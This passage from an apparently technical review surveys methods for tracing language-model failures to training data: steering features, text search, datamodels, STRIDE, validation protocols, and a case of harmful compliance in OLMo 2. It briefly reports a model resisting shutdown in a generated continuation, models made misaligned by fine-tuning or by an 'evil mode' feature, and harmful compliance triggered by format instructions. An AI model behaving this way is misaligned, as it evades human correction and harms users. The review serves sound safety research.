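Vetter and colleagues found their directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary (here 131,000 or more). Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or refusal. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice and, separately, on good advice in the same field, then listed the 200 features that training on harmful advice had strengthened most. From descriptions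 of these features and of the features that this training had weakened, they chose 25 to 39 candidates per model for steering.

About a fifth of the candidate features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning any of the four models on harmful advice. The strongest features in the other models reached 35%, 25% and 16%. The steering figures use the best strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Random features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, and steering against some of the harmful features made misaligned models behave well again. This is good evidence that the features can control the behaviour.

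The evidence about their origins is weaker. The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents from an open corpus as a stand-in. For each of 23 harmful features, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political posts.

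This retrieval shows what kind of text activates the features, but not whether the model learned them from such text. A feature that represents villains will respond to stories about villains however the model learned it, and the retrieved documents may not have been in the training data. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational and say the direct test would be to filter out or add such documents during pretraining, which they lacked the resources to do.

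They also ran a test that needed less compute, fine-tuning the models on the documents. Training on the top 1,000 documents for each feature strengthened 21 of the 23 features, so the documents do push the models in the expected direction. But when the researchers cleaned up the human text and turned it into prompts and responses, misalignment never exceeded 4.6%, and 32% of answers in that run were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced only 4.0% misalignment at the same learning rate.

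The subject of the documents therefore matters, and so does something about the form or wording of the synthetic responses. Vetter and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one. That would fit the weak effect of raw stories in fine-tuning, but it leaves open how much the same stories contribute in pretraining.

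### Exact matches in the training data

Text search needs neither gradients nor activations. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for word-for-word matches between a response and everything the institute's OLMo models trained on. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter model contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). The search has five steps.

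1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the data and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches with the least common combinations of words, about 23 for a response of 458 tokens.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents by BM25 against the prompt and response.

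Reading the whole corpus would be too slow, so the software does the first step with an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. This order puts identical passages next to each other, and the software finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. A search takes 4.5 seconds on average and runs on ordinary processors, but the index needs fast storage, of which Liu and colleagues use 40 terabytes.

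Exact matching is enough to check whether the training data contain distinctive text, such as a leaked test question, a copied paragraph or the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A developer can also use it to find the source of a questionable claim, since many of the documents come with a web address.

Small changes in wording can cause text search to miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

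Matches may also fall outside the part of the response that went wrong. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. This is partly because the decision is short, but a developer would learn little from these matches about why the model judged wrongly.

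Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output. A document can share a phrase with the output but have had almost no effect on it, perhaps because the model had already learned the phrase elsewhere. If a false claim appears in a thousand pages, OLMoTrace shows ten of them at random.

### Ranking by shared words

BM25 is more forgiving than exact matching because it ignores word order. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives the formula. Each word in the query adds this amount to a document's score:

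log(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) × F/(F + k(1 − b + bL))

N is the number of documents, n is the number that contain the word, F is how often the word appears in this document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The developer sets k and b. In a corpus of one million documents, the first factor is 11.5 for a word that appears in ten of them and 0.7 for a word that appears in half, so sharing the rare word counts about 17 times as much as sharing the common one. The second factor rises as the word repeats but never exceeds 1. When k is 1.2 and the document has average length, the second factor is 0.45 for one appearance and 0.89 for ten.

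*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) used BM25 as a baseline. BM25 has since often matched or beaten methods that use the model. Yu and colleagues describe the results as conflicting, with BM25 ahead of gradient methods on some benchmarks and behind on others.

Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in the kind of text researchers trace. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on novels. To test an attribution method, they had each model generate text, took one training step on the passages the method ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the generated text rose or fell. Their own method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model towards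 the output and another away from it, then looks for the training passages on which the two copies differ most.

| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Novels, top 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6% | 42.8% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 104.4% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 60.6% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 258.5% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 470.7% |

The Wikipedia result is the opposite of Chang and colleagues' finding that TrackStar's passages change a model more than BM25's, but the experiments differed. Chang and colleagues traced short answers from a much larger model and counted only increases in the probability of the right answer. Berdoz and colleagues traced whole sentences, which give BM25 many more words to match, and ran TrackStar without the part of its correction that depends on the queries.

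In the novels, the model had learned a style from many passages with few words in common, and BM25 did much worse than the methods that compare meaning or loss. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the model without the passages each method had selected. Removing DABGO's selection damaged the model's predictions most, though this check covered only four outputs.

BM25 is a sensible first method for tracing a false statement that contains a name, date or unusual phrase. It is a poor choice for tracing a trait, style or habit of reasoning, because the responsible texts may share no distinctive words with the output.

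### Predicting behaviour from the training set

Retraining on random subsets requires no assumption about which texts look relevant. Suppose a researcher has a large fixed corpus and three extra texts. Texts A and B say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and text C says that Canberra is. The query f is the log-probability of "Sydney" minus that of "Canberra". The researcher trains a separate model on the corpus plus each of the eight possible combinations of the extra texts, then fits a linear formula that predicts f from which texts were present. The numbers here are invented.

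| Extra texts | Measured f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| A and B | 4 | 5 |
| C | −2 | −1 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 3 |

The best fit is f ≈ 1 + 2A + 2B − 2C, where each letter is 1 if that text is present and 0 if absent. The three weights are the influence scores. If the researcher had started with all three texts and removed one at a time, A and B would both have scored zero, because either is enough to teach the error. The regression gives both a positive weight because its subsets include cases where only one was present. It also correctly predicts that removing both will lower f by 4. Its prediction for each subset is off by 1, because a second copy adds nothing and a linear formula can't represent that.

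Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures. For each picture whose classification they wanted to explain, they recorded how far the correct label's score exceeded the highest score of any wrong label, then fitted a weight for every training picture to predict this margin. The fit penalized the total size of the weights, which set most of them to zero and kept only the pictures that clearly helped the prediction. They used the same networks for every picture, so explaining another one took little extra computation.

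The predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the results of training on new random subsets. They were also accurate when the training pictures to remove were chosen to change the result for one test picture. For half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures chosen this way made the classifier mislabel the test picture.

Each network took 17 seconds to train, so the full set needed about a week on a machine with eight A100 chips. This approach is infeasible for language models, since training 300,000 versions of the model that Tice and colleagues studied would take six billion chip-hours. Training fewer networks makes the weights unreliable. *DsDm* (2024) notes that the regression recovers the right weights given enough trained models, but that training those models takes the most compute.

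Like most attribution methods, datamodels predict an average over retraining runs, so they might show no strong cause for a failure that appeared in only one of several identical runs.

### Imitating the retrained models

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to keep the regression without the retraining. They randomly assign each training example to several overlapping subsets. For each subset, they train a small steering operator that reads the unchanged model's activations and shifts its next-token scores. The operator learns to improve predictions on texts in its subset without changing predictions on other texts. To trace an output, they apply each operator in turn, record how much the loss on that output falls, and fit a weight for every training example, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

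The largest experiment had 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million training examples, so the fit has far more unknown weights than measurements. It can work only if very few examples matter. If one of seven examples is responsible, three subsets are enough to identify it from the pattern of responses, as long as each example belongs to a different combination of subsets. If 50 of the 11.4 million examples are responsible, the mathematical theory suggests that about 617 subsets would be enough.

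That assumption is doubtful for language models, since Grosse and colleagues found influence spread thinly over far more than 50 sequences. Dagli and colleagues also write that the operators fit the effects of actual retraining, but the procedure uses no retrained models. It assumes that a small correction that helps with a subset acts like training on that subset.

The researchers retrained models to check the results. They pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters and measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

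| Method | LDS, 897 million parameters | LDS, 1.38 billion parameters | Hours for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.144 | Not run | 116.1 |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| GTE | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |

AirRep is a text encoder trained to predict influence, and GTE is an ordinary text-embedding model. STRIDE's reported 12-fold speed advantage is over AirRep, and it was about five times as fast as LoGra. Dagli and colleagues estimated the AirRep and LoGra runtimes from partial runs. GTE took less than a third of STRIDE's time. STRIDE had the highest accuracy at every size, but a correlation of 0.17 is low. On fine-tuned models, STRIDE beat AirRep on two datasets and lost to it on two.

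Such scores are a reason to be cautious about striking single results. When OLMo 2 7B continued "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be silenced, STRIDE's top result was advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown. That document may have influenced the output through the words "shut down", but nobody has retrained the model without it to check.

A test with leaked benchmark problems shows more clearly whether a method finds training data that affected the model or only matching text. Dagli and colleagues added mathematics problems from a benchmark to the fine-tuning data of small models and checked which methods could find them. AirRep retrieved 89.8% of the problems that the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it had not, so it was finding identical text whether or not the model had learned it. LoGra's most extreme scores included 62.1% of the leaked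 problems, and adding STRIDE's results raised this to 74.2%, which suggests that gradients and activations pick up partly different effects. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could exploit such differences by choosing whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

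## Checking whether an influence estimate is right

Two attribution methods can rank the same training data quite differently for the same failure, and the rankings alone don't show which one to trust. Before deleting data based on a ranking, a developer needs outside evidence that the ranking is right. Researchers use five main tests, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
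|---|---|---|
| Reading the top examples | The ranking makes sense to a person | Whether those examples changed the model |
| Recovering a planted cause | The method can find that kind of cause | Whether it can find subtler, natural causes |
| Leave-one-out retraining | The estimate is right for one example | How examples act together |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | The scores predict behaviour across random subsets of the data | The size of the effects, and rare causes |
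| Retraining without the top-ranked group | The group contributed to the failure | Which of its members mattered |

### Reading the top examples

Reading the top-ranked documents takes a few minutes and can expose a badly chosen query. It can also mislead readers about influence, because a document that repeats the model's false claim may have had no effect on the model, while one that looks irrelevant may have had a large effect.

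The second error is probably common. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on 15 grammatical constructions. For 14 of the constructions, less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the construction, and for the other, 34.1% did. A reader who expected the construction to appear would have dismissed most of each list, although retraining showed that the sentences without it mattered.

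### Planting a cause

In a planted-cause test, the experimenter inserts or isolates certain training examples and checks whether the method ranks them first. Ladhak and colleagues, for example, put swapped names into news summaries. This is the most common test for language models because the right answer is available without hundreds of training runs.

Influence functions did poorly in an early test of this kind on chat models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples. The model then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly the cause. The researchers then measured how often each method ranked a harmful example first.

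| Method | 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 20 harmful, 230 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient comparison | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| Activation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% |

DataInf quickly approximates influence functions for fine-tuned models. None of the influence methods beat chance on the larger set, where a random choice would be harmful 8% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, the influence methods picked texts about recycling paper and linear regression, while activation similarity picked one about identity theft.

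Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the failure. The inverse Hessian is hard to approximate in a large model, it is unclear whether fine-tuning has converged, and a change in the parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. They suspected that earlier successes came from favourable case studies.

The failure was real, but the success of activation similarity is harder to interpret. Only the harmful examples resembled the query, so a method that looked for similar text would have scored well whether or not that text had any influence. In another test, the model learned ten sentence transformations, and the researchers assumed that the most influential examples for a question would be those with the same transformation. Activation similarity scored 100% there too, but the score depends on that assumption.

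*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmark tasks for attribution methods, adds the missing decoys. One test hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds safe replies to harmful requests, which look much like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. In the first two columns below, a score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above all the other data. The last column covers fact tracing and gives the share of supporting documents that each method ranked in its top 50. All results are for Llama 3.2 1B.

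| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples with decoys | Evidence for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| BM25 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.236 |

The decoys lowered every attribution method's score. With an 8-billion-parameter model, activation similarity fell from an almost perfect 0.989 to 0.585. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A developer who only wants to remove unsafe text from a dataset is therefore better off with a classifier like WildGuard, which doesn't estimate influence.

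BM25's low score on facts partly reflects the design of the test. In earlier benchmarks, the supporting documents shared words with the query, and BM25 often won. Jiao and colleagues removed that advantage by consistently replacing names in the documents, such as "Microsoft" with "Google". The result shows that gradients carry information beyond shared words, but when a developer traces a natural error, the error and the training documents behind it will often share words.

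The third kind of task was choosing training data. A model pretrained for 30,000 steps and then trained briefly on the chosen data averaged 49.83% on seven tests with random data, 50.26% with data chosen by gradient similarity, and 50.63% with data chosen by a classifier of educational value. Gradient similarity took about ten times as much compute as the classifier. In a fine-tuning experiment, three random selections of data gave scores from 59.4% to 60.9% on the same test, a spread as large as many of the differences between methods. No method was best on all the tasks.

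*DATE-LM* suggests another reason for the poor results of 2024. Methods that scale all gradients to the same length consistently beat those that multiply the raw gradients. All three influence methods that Li and colleagues tested used raw gradients, so a few examples with large gradients may have ranked above the harmful ones.

### Isolating a cause in ordinary text

Inserted examples tend to be more distinctive than natural causes. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed natural examples. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern. If only the first model answered a test question correctly, they treated the removed sentences as the source of its answer. They then checked whether influence estimates ranked those sentences highly.

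They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. The four grammatical patterns were:

- quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars";
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself";
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?";
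- words such as "anymore" that need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore".

For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

Filtering worked well for most of the grammar. With the largest corpus, removing the "anymore" sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. Facts were much harder to remove, and accuracy on them fell by only 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. The results for facts come from the small sets that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which had only 52 facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

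The researchers compared three estimators, each on a sample of 5 million sentences, with BM25 as the baseline. K-FAC estimates curvature in the most detail, TrackStar uses a simpler estimate, and GradSim uses none. Each query contrasted the right and wrong versions of a sentence. The score was the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property (precision among the top ten).

For quantifiers after "there are", precision reached 86%. It reached at most 51% for question order and for words like "anymore". For reflexives it reached 30%, while BM25 scored 100%. The right and wrong versions of a reflexive sentence differ only in a word like "himself", so matching that word was probably enough for BM25. For facts, the best estimator reached 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, and BM25 did worse. K-FAC was the most consistent estimator, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim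 was the weakest.

Most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly for Wikipedia facts did not state the fact. Of the sentences ranked in the top ten, 66% named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight.

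These figures probably understate how well the estimators did. For rarer names, the filter also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two entities, but the precision score counted a sentence as correct only if it named both. Some of the "wrong" sentences may therefore be among those whose removal made the model lose the fact. Similarly, a top-ranked sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it could well help a model choose "himself". Across all sentences, those with the property had higher average influence than those without it in most comparisons.

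The experiment used a single random seed, which matters most for the results on facts. The filtered model's net loss of 3.2 points on 3,221 Wikipedia facts is about 100 facts. Since it lost 261, it must have gained around 160 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing names. If "Warsaw" is removed, for example, the model can no longer wrongly give it as the Czech capital. But two models trained on identical data with different seeds would also get different facts right, and without a second seed nobody can tell how many of the 261 losses were due to chance.

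### Leaving one example out

Retraining without a single example measures its influence directly, but the effect is often too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Each run starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different values of the query f.

Suppose removing an example lowers f by 0.01 on average, while f varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher would need about 20,000 training runs with the example and 20,000 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. If the researcher removes 100 such examples together and their effects add up, f falls by 1, and two runs with the examples and two without them are enough.

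Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". They treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing data changes that distribution. In their small experiments, common attribution methods predicted this change well when one example was removed. Noise in the retraining that Basu and colleagues used as their standard may therefore explain some of the poor results that led them to call influence functions fragile.

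Looking at the distribution also reveals effects that don't show up in the average. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A point like that could make a failure appear in some runs but not others.

Attribution scores are noisy too. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn give inconsistent scores across training runs that differ only in how the data is shuffled. Averaging the scores over several trained models reduces this noise.

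Even without noise, leave-one-out would mislead a developer about groups such as the thousand pages with the same false claim. A method could correctly predict that removing any one page has zero effect and still not help the developer get rid of the claim.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also recommends distinguishing the quantity a method is meant to estimate from the method's approximation of it. For influence functions, that quantity is the proximal Bregman response, so disagreement with leave-one-out retraining doesn't by itself show a mistake in the calculation.

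### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which avoids the problem of tiny effects by changing a large part of the data at once. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of it.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. As *dattri* (2024) explains, this sum serves as the method's prediction of f for a model trained on that subset.
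3. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their values of f.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured values, which compares only their rank order. With several queries, average the correlations.

The following example uses invented numbers for five subsets, with rank 1 as the lowest value.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured f | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
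|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | 1.9 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1.3 | 4 | 2.8 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1.6 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |

With M subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (M(M² − 1))

Here that is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean the method put all the subsets in the right order, and a random order would score about 0 on average. Five subsets are too few for a real test, because a random order would score 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

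Random variation between runs also lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect. Let λ be the variance of f between seeds divided by its variance between subsets, and let R be the number of models trained on each subset. Then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and nearly exact for rank correlation in their tests. Their estimates of λ for three models give the following limits on the expected score of even a perfect method.

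| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small pictures | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An LDS of 0.45 would be close to perfect in the first row with one run per subset and mediocre in the last, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare. *TRAK* reports lower scores with one model per subset than with five, as the formula predicts.

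Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models per subset, estimating the noise from the difference between them, and subtracting it. Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904. With this correction, they reproduced the usual five-seed LDS using a fifth to a half as many training runs. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets. On the pictures, 32 subsets then gave the accuracy that normally requires 96.

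LDS tests causal predictions without anyone having to decide which examples look relevant, but it has limits that matter for tracing failures. It ignores the size of effects, so doubling every predicted change leaves the LDS unchanged. It also tests only predictions made by adding up each example's score. Suppose a model learns a bad habit only if its data contain text A or B together with text C or D. Of the six possible pairs of texts, four produce the habit and two don't. By symmetry, all four texts should get the same score, so every pair has the same sum and the scores can't tell the pairs apart. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows this loss of information on a task with 12 groups of examples, where its model predicted the outcomes with a rank correlation of 0.164 when used directly, but only 0.031 after being reduced to one score per group.

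Random subsets are also a poor test of whether a method can find rare causes. Suppose 20 examples in a large dataset cause a failure, and any five of them are enough to produce it. A random half of the data contains at least five of the 20 more than 99% of the time, so nearly every retrained model shows the failure. The remaining variation in f comes from other examples, and a method could score well by predicting that variation while missing all 20.

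### Removing the top-ranked group

The most direct way to test a ranking is to remove its top examples, retrain, and measure the failure again. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports an unusually careful test of this kind. The researchers trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, using the same data order but different random starting parameters. For each of the 15 grammatical constructions, they set aside all sentences containing it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

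They then retrained each model without those sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. Removing any 60,000 sentences could do some damage, so they also retrained without three other groups of the same size:

- random sentences with the same length and similar word frequencies;
- the sentences that BM25 ranked closest to the test vocabulary;
- sentences that contained the construction, for the five constructions with enough of them.

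The test sentences were also separate from the ones used to compute influence, so the ranking could not succeed by picking texts that mattered only for those sentences.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random group for all 15 constructions in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the BM25 group and, to the researchers' surprise, more than removing sentences that contained the construction. Removing the sentences chosen for one construction mainly affected that construction, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

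This is strong evidence, from models pretrained from scratch, that the rankings found sentences that matter. It is weaker evidence about individual sentences, since a few thousand of the 60,000 could have caused most of the drops. It also doesn't show that the scores predict the size of a drop. The drops were largest for constructions that the models had barely learned, where small changes in the data may easily change the answer. Scores for single sentences can also miss groups whose members substitute for one another, so a different set of 60,000 might have had a larger effect.

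The experiment took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were a hundred times smaller than many that developers use. Larger models may also behave differently, since Grosse and colleagues found that the influential texts became more abstract as models grew.

### When methods agree

Because retraining takes so much computation, a developer might instead run two attribution methods and trust a ranking that both support. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth tested how often methods agree. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and used 12 methods to score 1,000 documents for each of the resulting 35 models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words.

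Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was close to zero. The pattern was similar across all the models. Even methods within the gradient family agreed only moderately on the full ranking.

The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only pairings of word-based and embedding methods exceeded 65%. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one method can sometimes substitute for another from the same family even when their full rankings correlate poorly.

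That conclusion needs some care when applied to tracing failures, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. A method that ranks every document in exactly the opposite order therefore counts as perfectly predictable. A developer who relied on that ranking would confuse the examples that cause a failure with those that prevent it.

Agreement between related methods is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because the methods can share the same error. For example, two gradient methods may both score examples too highly because they share the query's format. Agreement between a gradient method and a text search is stronger evidence, but much rarer. These comparisons don't show which method is right when they disagree.

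### A minimum protocol

A check on a ranking can be smaller than the grammar experiment, but it should keep the same controls. The following steps are close to the minimum for a developer who plans to act on the result.

1. Split the prompts that show the failure into two sets before computing any scores. Use one for the query and keep the other for testing.
2. Decide in advance how many examples to remove. Choosing the number afterwards makes it easy to find one that happens to work.
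3. Build two comparison groups of the same size, a random one matched for length and source, and the top results from BM25.
4. Train on the full data and on the data without each group, using at least five seeds. Use the same five seeds for every version of the data.
5. Measure f and the failure rate on the held-out prompts, and test some unrelated abilities as well.
6. Compare the versions seed by seed. The ranking passes if removing the top group reduces the failure more than removing either comparison group does.

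Using five seeds rather than three makes it less likely that a ranking will pass by chance. If the ranking were no better than chance, removing the top group would beat removing the random group in all five seeds only once in 32 tries, compared with once in eight for three seeds.

Training on four versions of the data with five seeds each takes 20 runs, which is manageable for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples but would take 400,000 chip-hours for the pretrained models that Tice and colleagues studied. A developer tracing a pretraining failure can instead run the protocol on a smaller model that shows the same failure, or continue training from a checkpoint shortly before the failure appears. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues in which training data affected small and large models in correlated ways, which gives some support for using a smaller model.

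The unrelated tests in step 5 matter because a ranking may pick out generally useful data. If removing the top group makes the model worse at everything, a lower rate of confident false answers may only mean that the model has become less capable. Removing the BM25 group can also show whether the ranking was worth computing. If this helps just as much as removing the top group, the developer can use text search for the next failure of that kind.

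If no removal changes the failure, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining data may be enough to cause the failure without the top group. Repeating the test with two and then four times as many examples helps distinguish these explanations. If the failure starts to shrink once the group is large enough, this suggests that the model learned the same thing from many examples. If removing even the largest group reduces the failure no more than removing the random one, the developer should revisit the query or the method before deleting anything.

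## Repairing a model by changing its training data

Once a ranking has passed its checks, a developer can delete the top-ranked examples, give them less weight, correct their labels or rewrite their text, and then train the model again. Which repair works depends on what caused the failure. In OLMo 2 7B, researchers removed most of a failure that came largely from wrongly labelled data.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

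In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared OLMo 2 before and after preference training. Before, the model refused nearly every harmful request. Afterwards, it still refused most harmful requests made on their own, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction about the answer's form, such as a length limit. The instruction did not have to be related to the request.

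The researchers measured the failure by collecting 100 responses to each of 120 prompts of this kind. A judge model rated 7.63% of the responses as harmful. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the rate was about 25%. Standard safety tests can easily miss this failure because they usually contain harmful requests without such additions.

The developers built the preference data automatically. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The software paired the highest-graded response, marked as preferred, with one chosen at random from the rest. For some harmful requests, the preferred response complied and the other refused, so training on the pair taught the model to comply. Nobody had planted these pairs, so this is a more realistic test of tracing than most.

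### Discovery by clustering

Xiao and Aranguri found the failure without knowing what to look for. They gave real user prompts to the model from before preference training and to the model from after it. For each prompt p, with the earlier response r₀ and the later response r₁, they computed a behaviour vector:

b = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

Here a stands for the activations, averaged over the response. They computed a similar datapoint vector for each training pair, which consists of a prompt q, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻:

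d = a(q, r⁺) − a(q, r⁻)

All the activations came from the earlier model, so the vectors are comparable. The behaviour vector points in the direction the model's response moved, and the datapoint vector points in the direction the pair should push it. The score is their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

For example, suppose each vector has only two entries and b is (3, 4). A pair with the vector (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so it pushes the model in almost the same direction as the change in behaviour. A pair with the vector (4, −3) scores 0 and is probably unrelated. Swapping the first pair's labels would change its vector to (−4, −3) and its score to −0.96.

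The researchers put the scores in a grid with one row for each user prompt and one column for each training pair. They used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar rows or columns into groups. A sample of 350 prompts and 350 pairs produced several recognisable clusters, including one where the model had started to put titles in bold and another where it had started to give longer replies to short greetings. A third linked harmful prompts that contained detailed instructions to training pairs whose preferred response complied.

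Direct measurements confirmed the two harmless habits. Preference training had raised the number of bold markers from about 1.1 to 6.1 per response and lengthened the average reply to a greeting from about 20 to 34 tokens. The same clusters appeared in fresh samples. But a person still has to read the clusters and recognise a failure, and small samples miss rare failures. A failure that affects one prompt in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 350.

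### Ranking the preference pairs

To trace the failure, Xiao and Aranguri needed a query that separated it from harmful compliance in general. They had another language model write 8,000 harmful prompts and tested each on the earlier and later models, with and without a harmless instruction. They kept 150 prompts that produced a harmful response only from the later model and only with the instruction. For each of these prompts, they subtracted the activations of a harmless response from those of a harmful one, then averaged the 150 differences.

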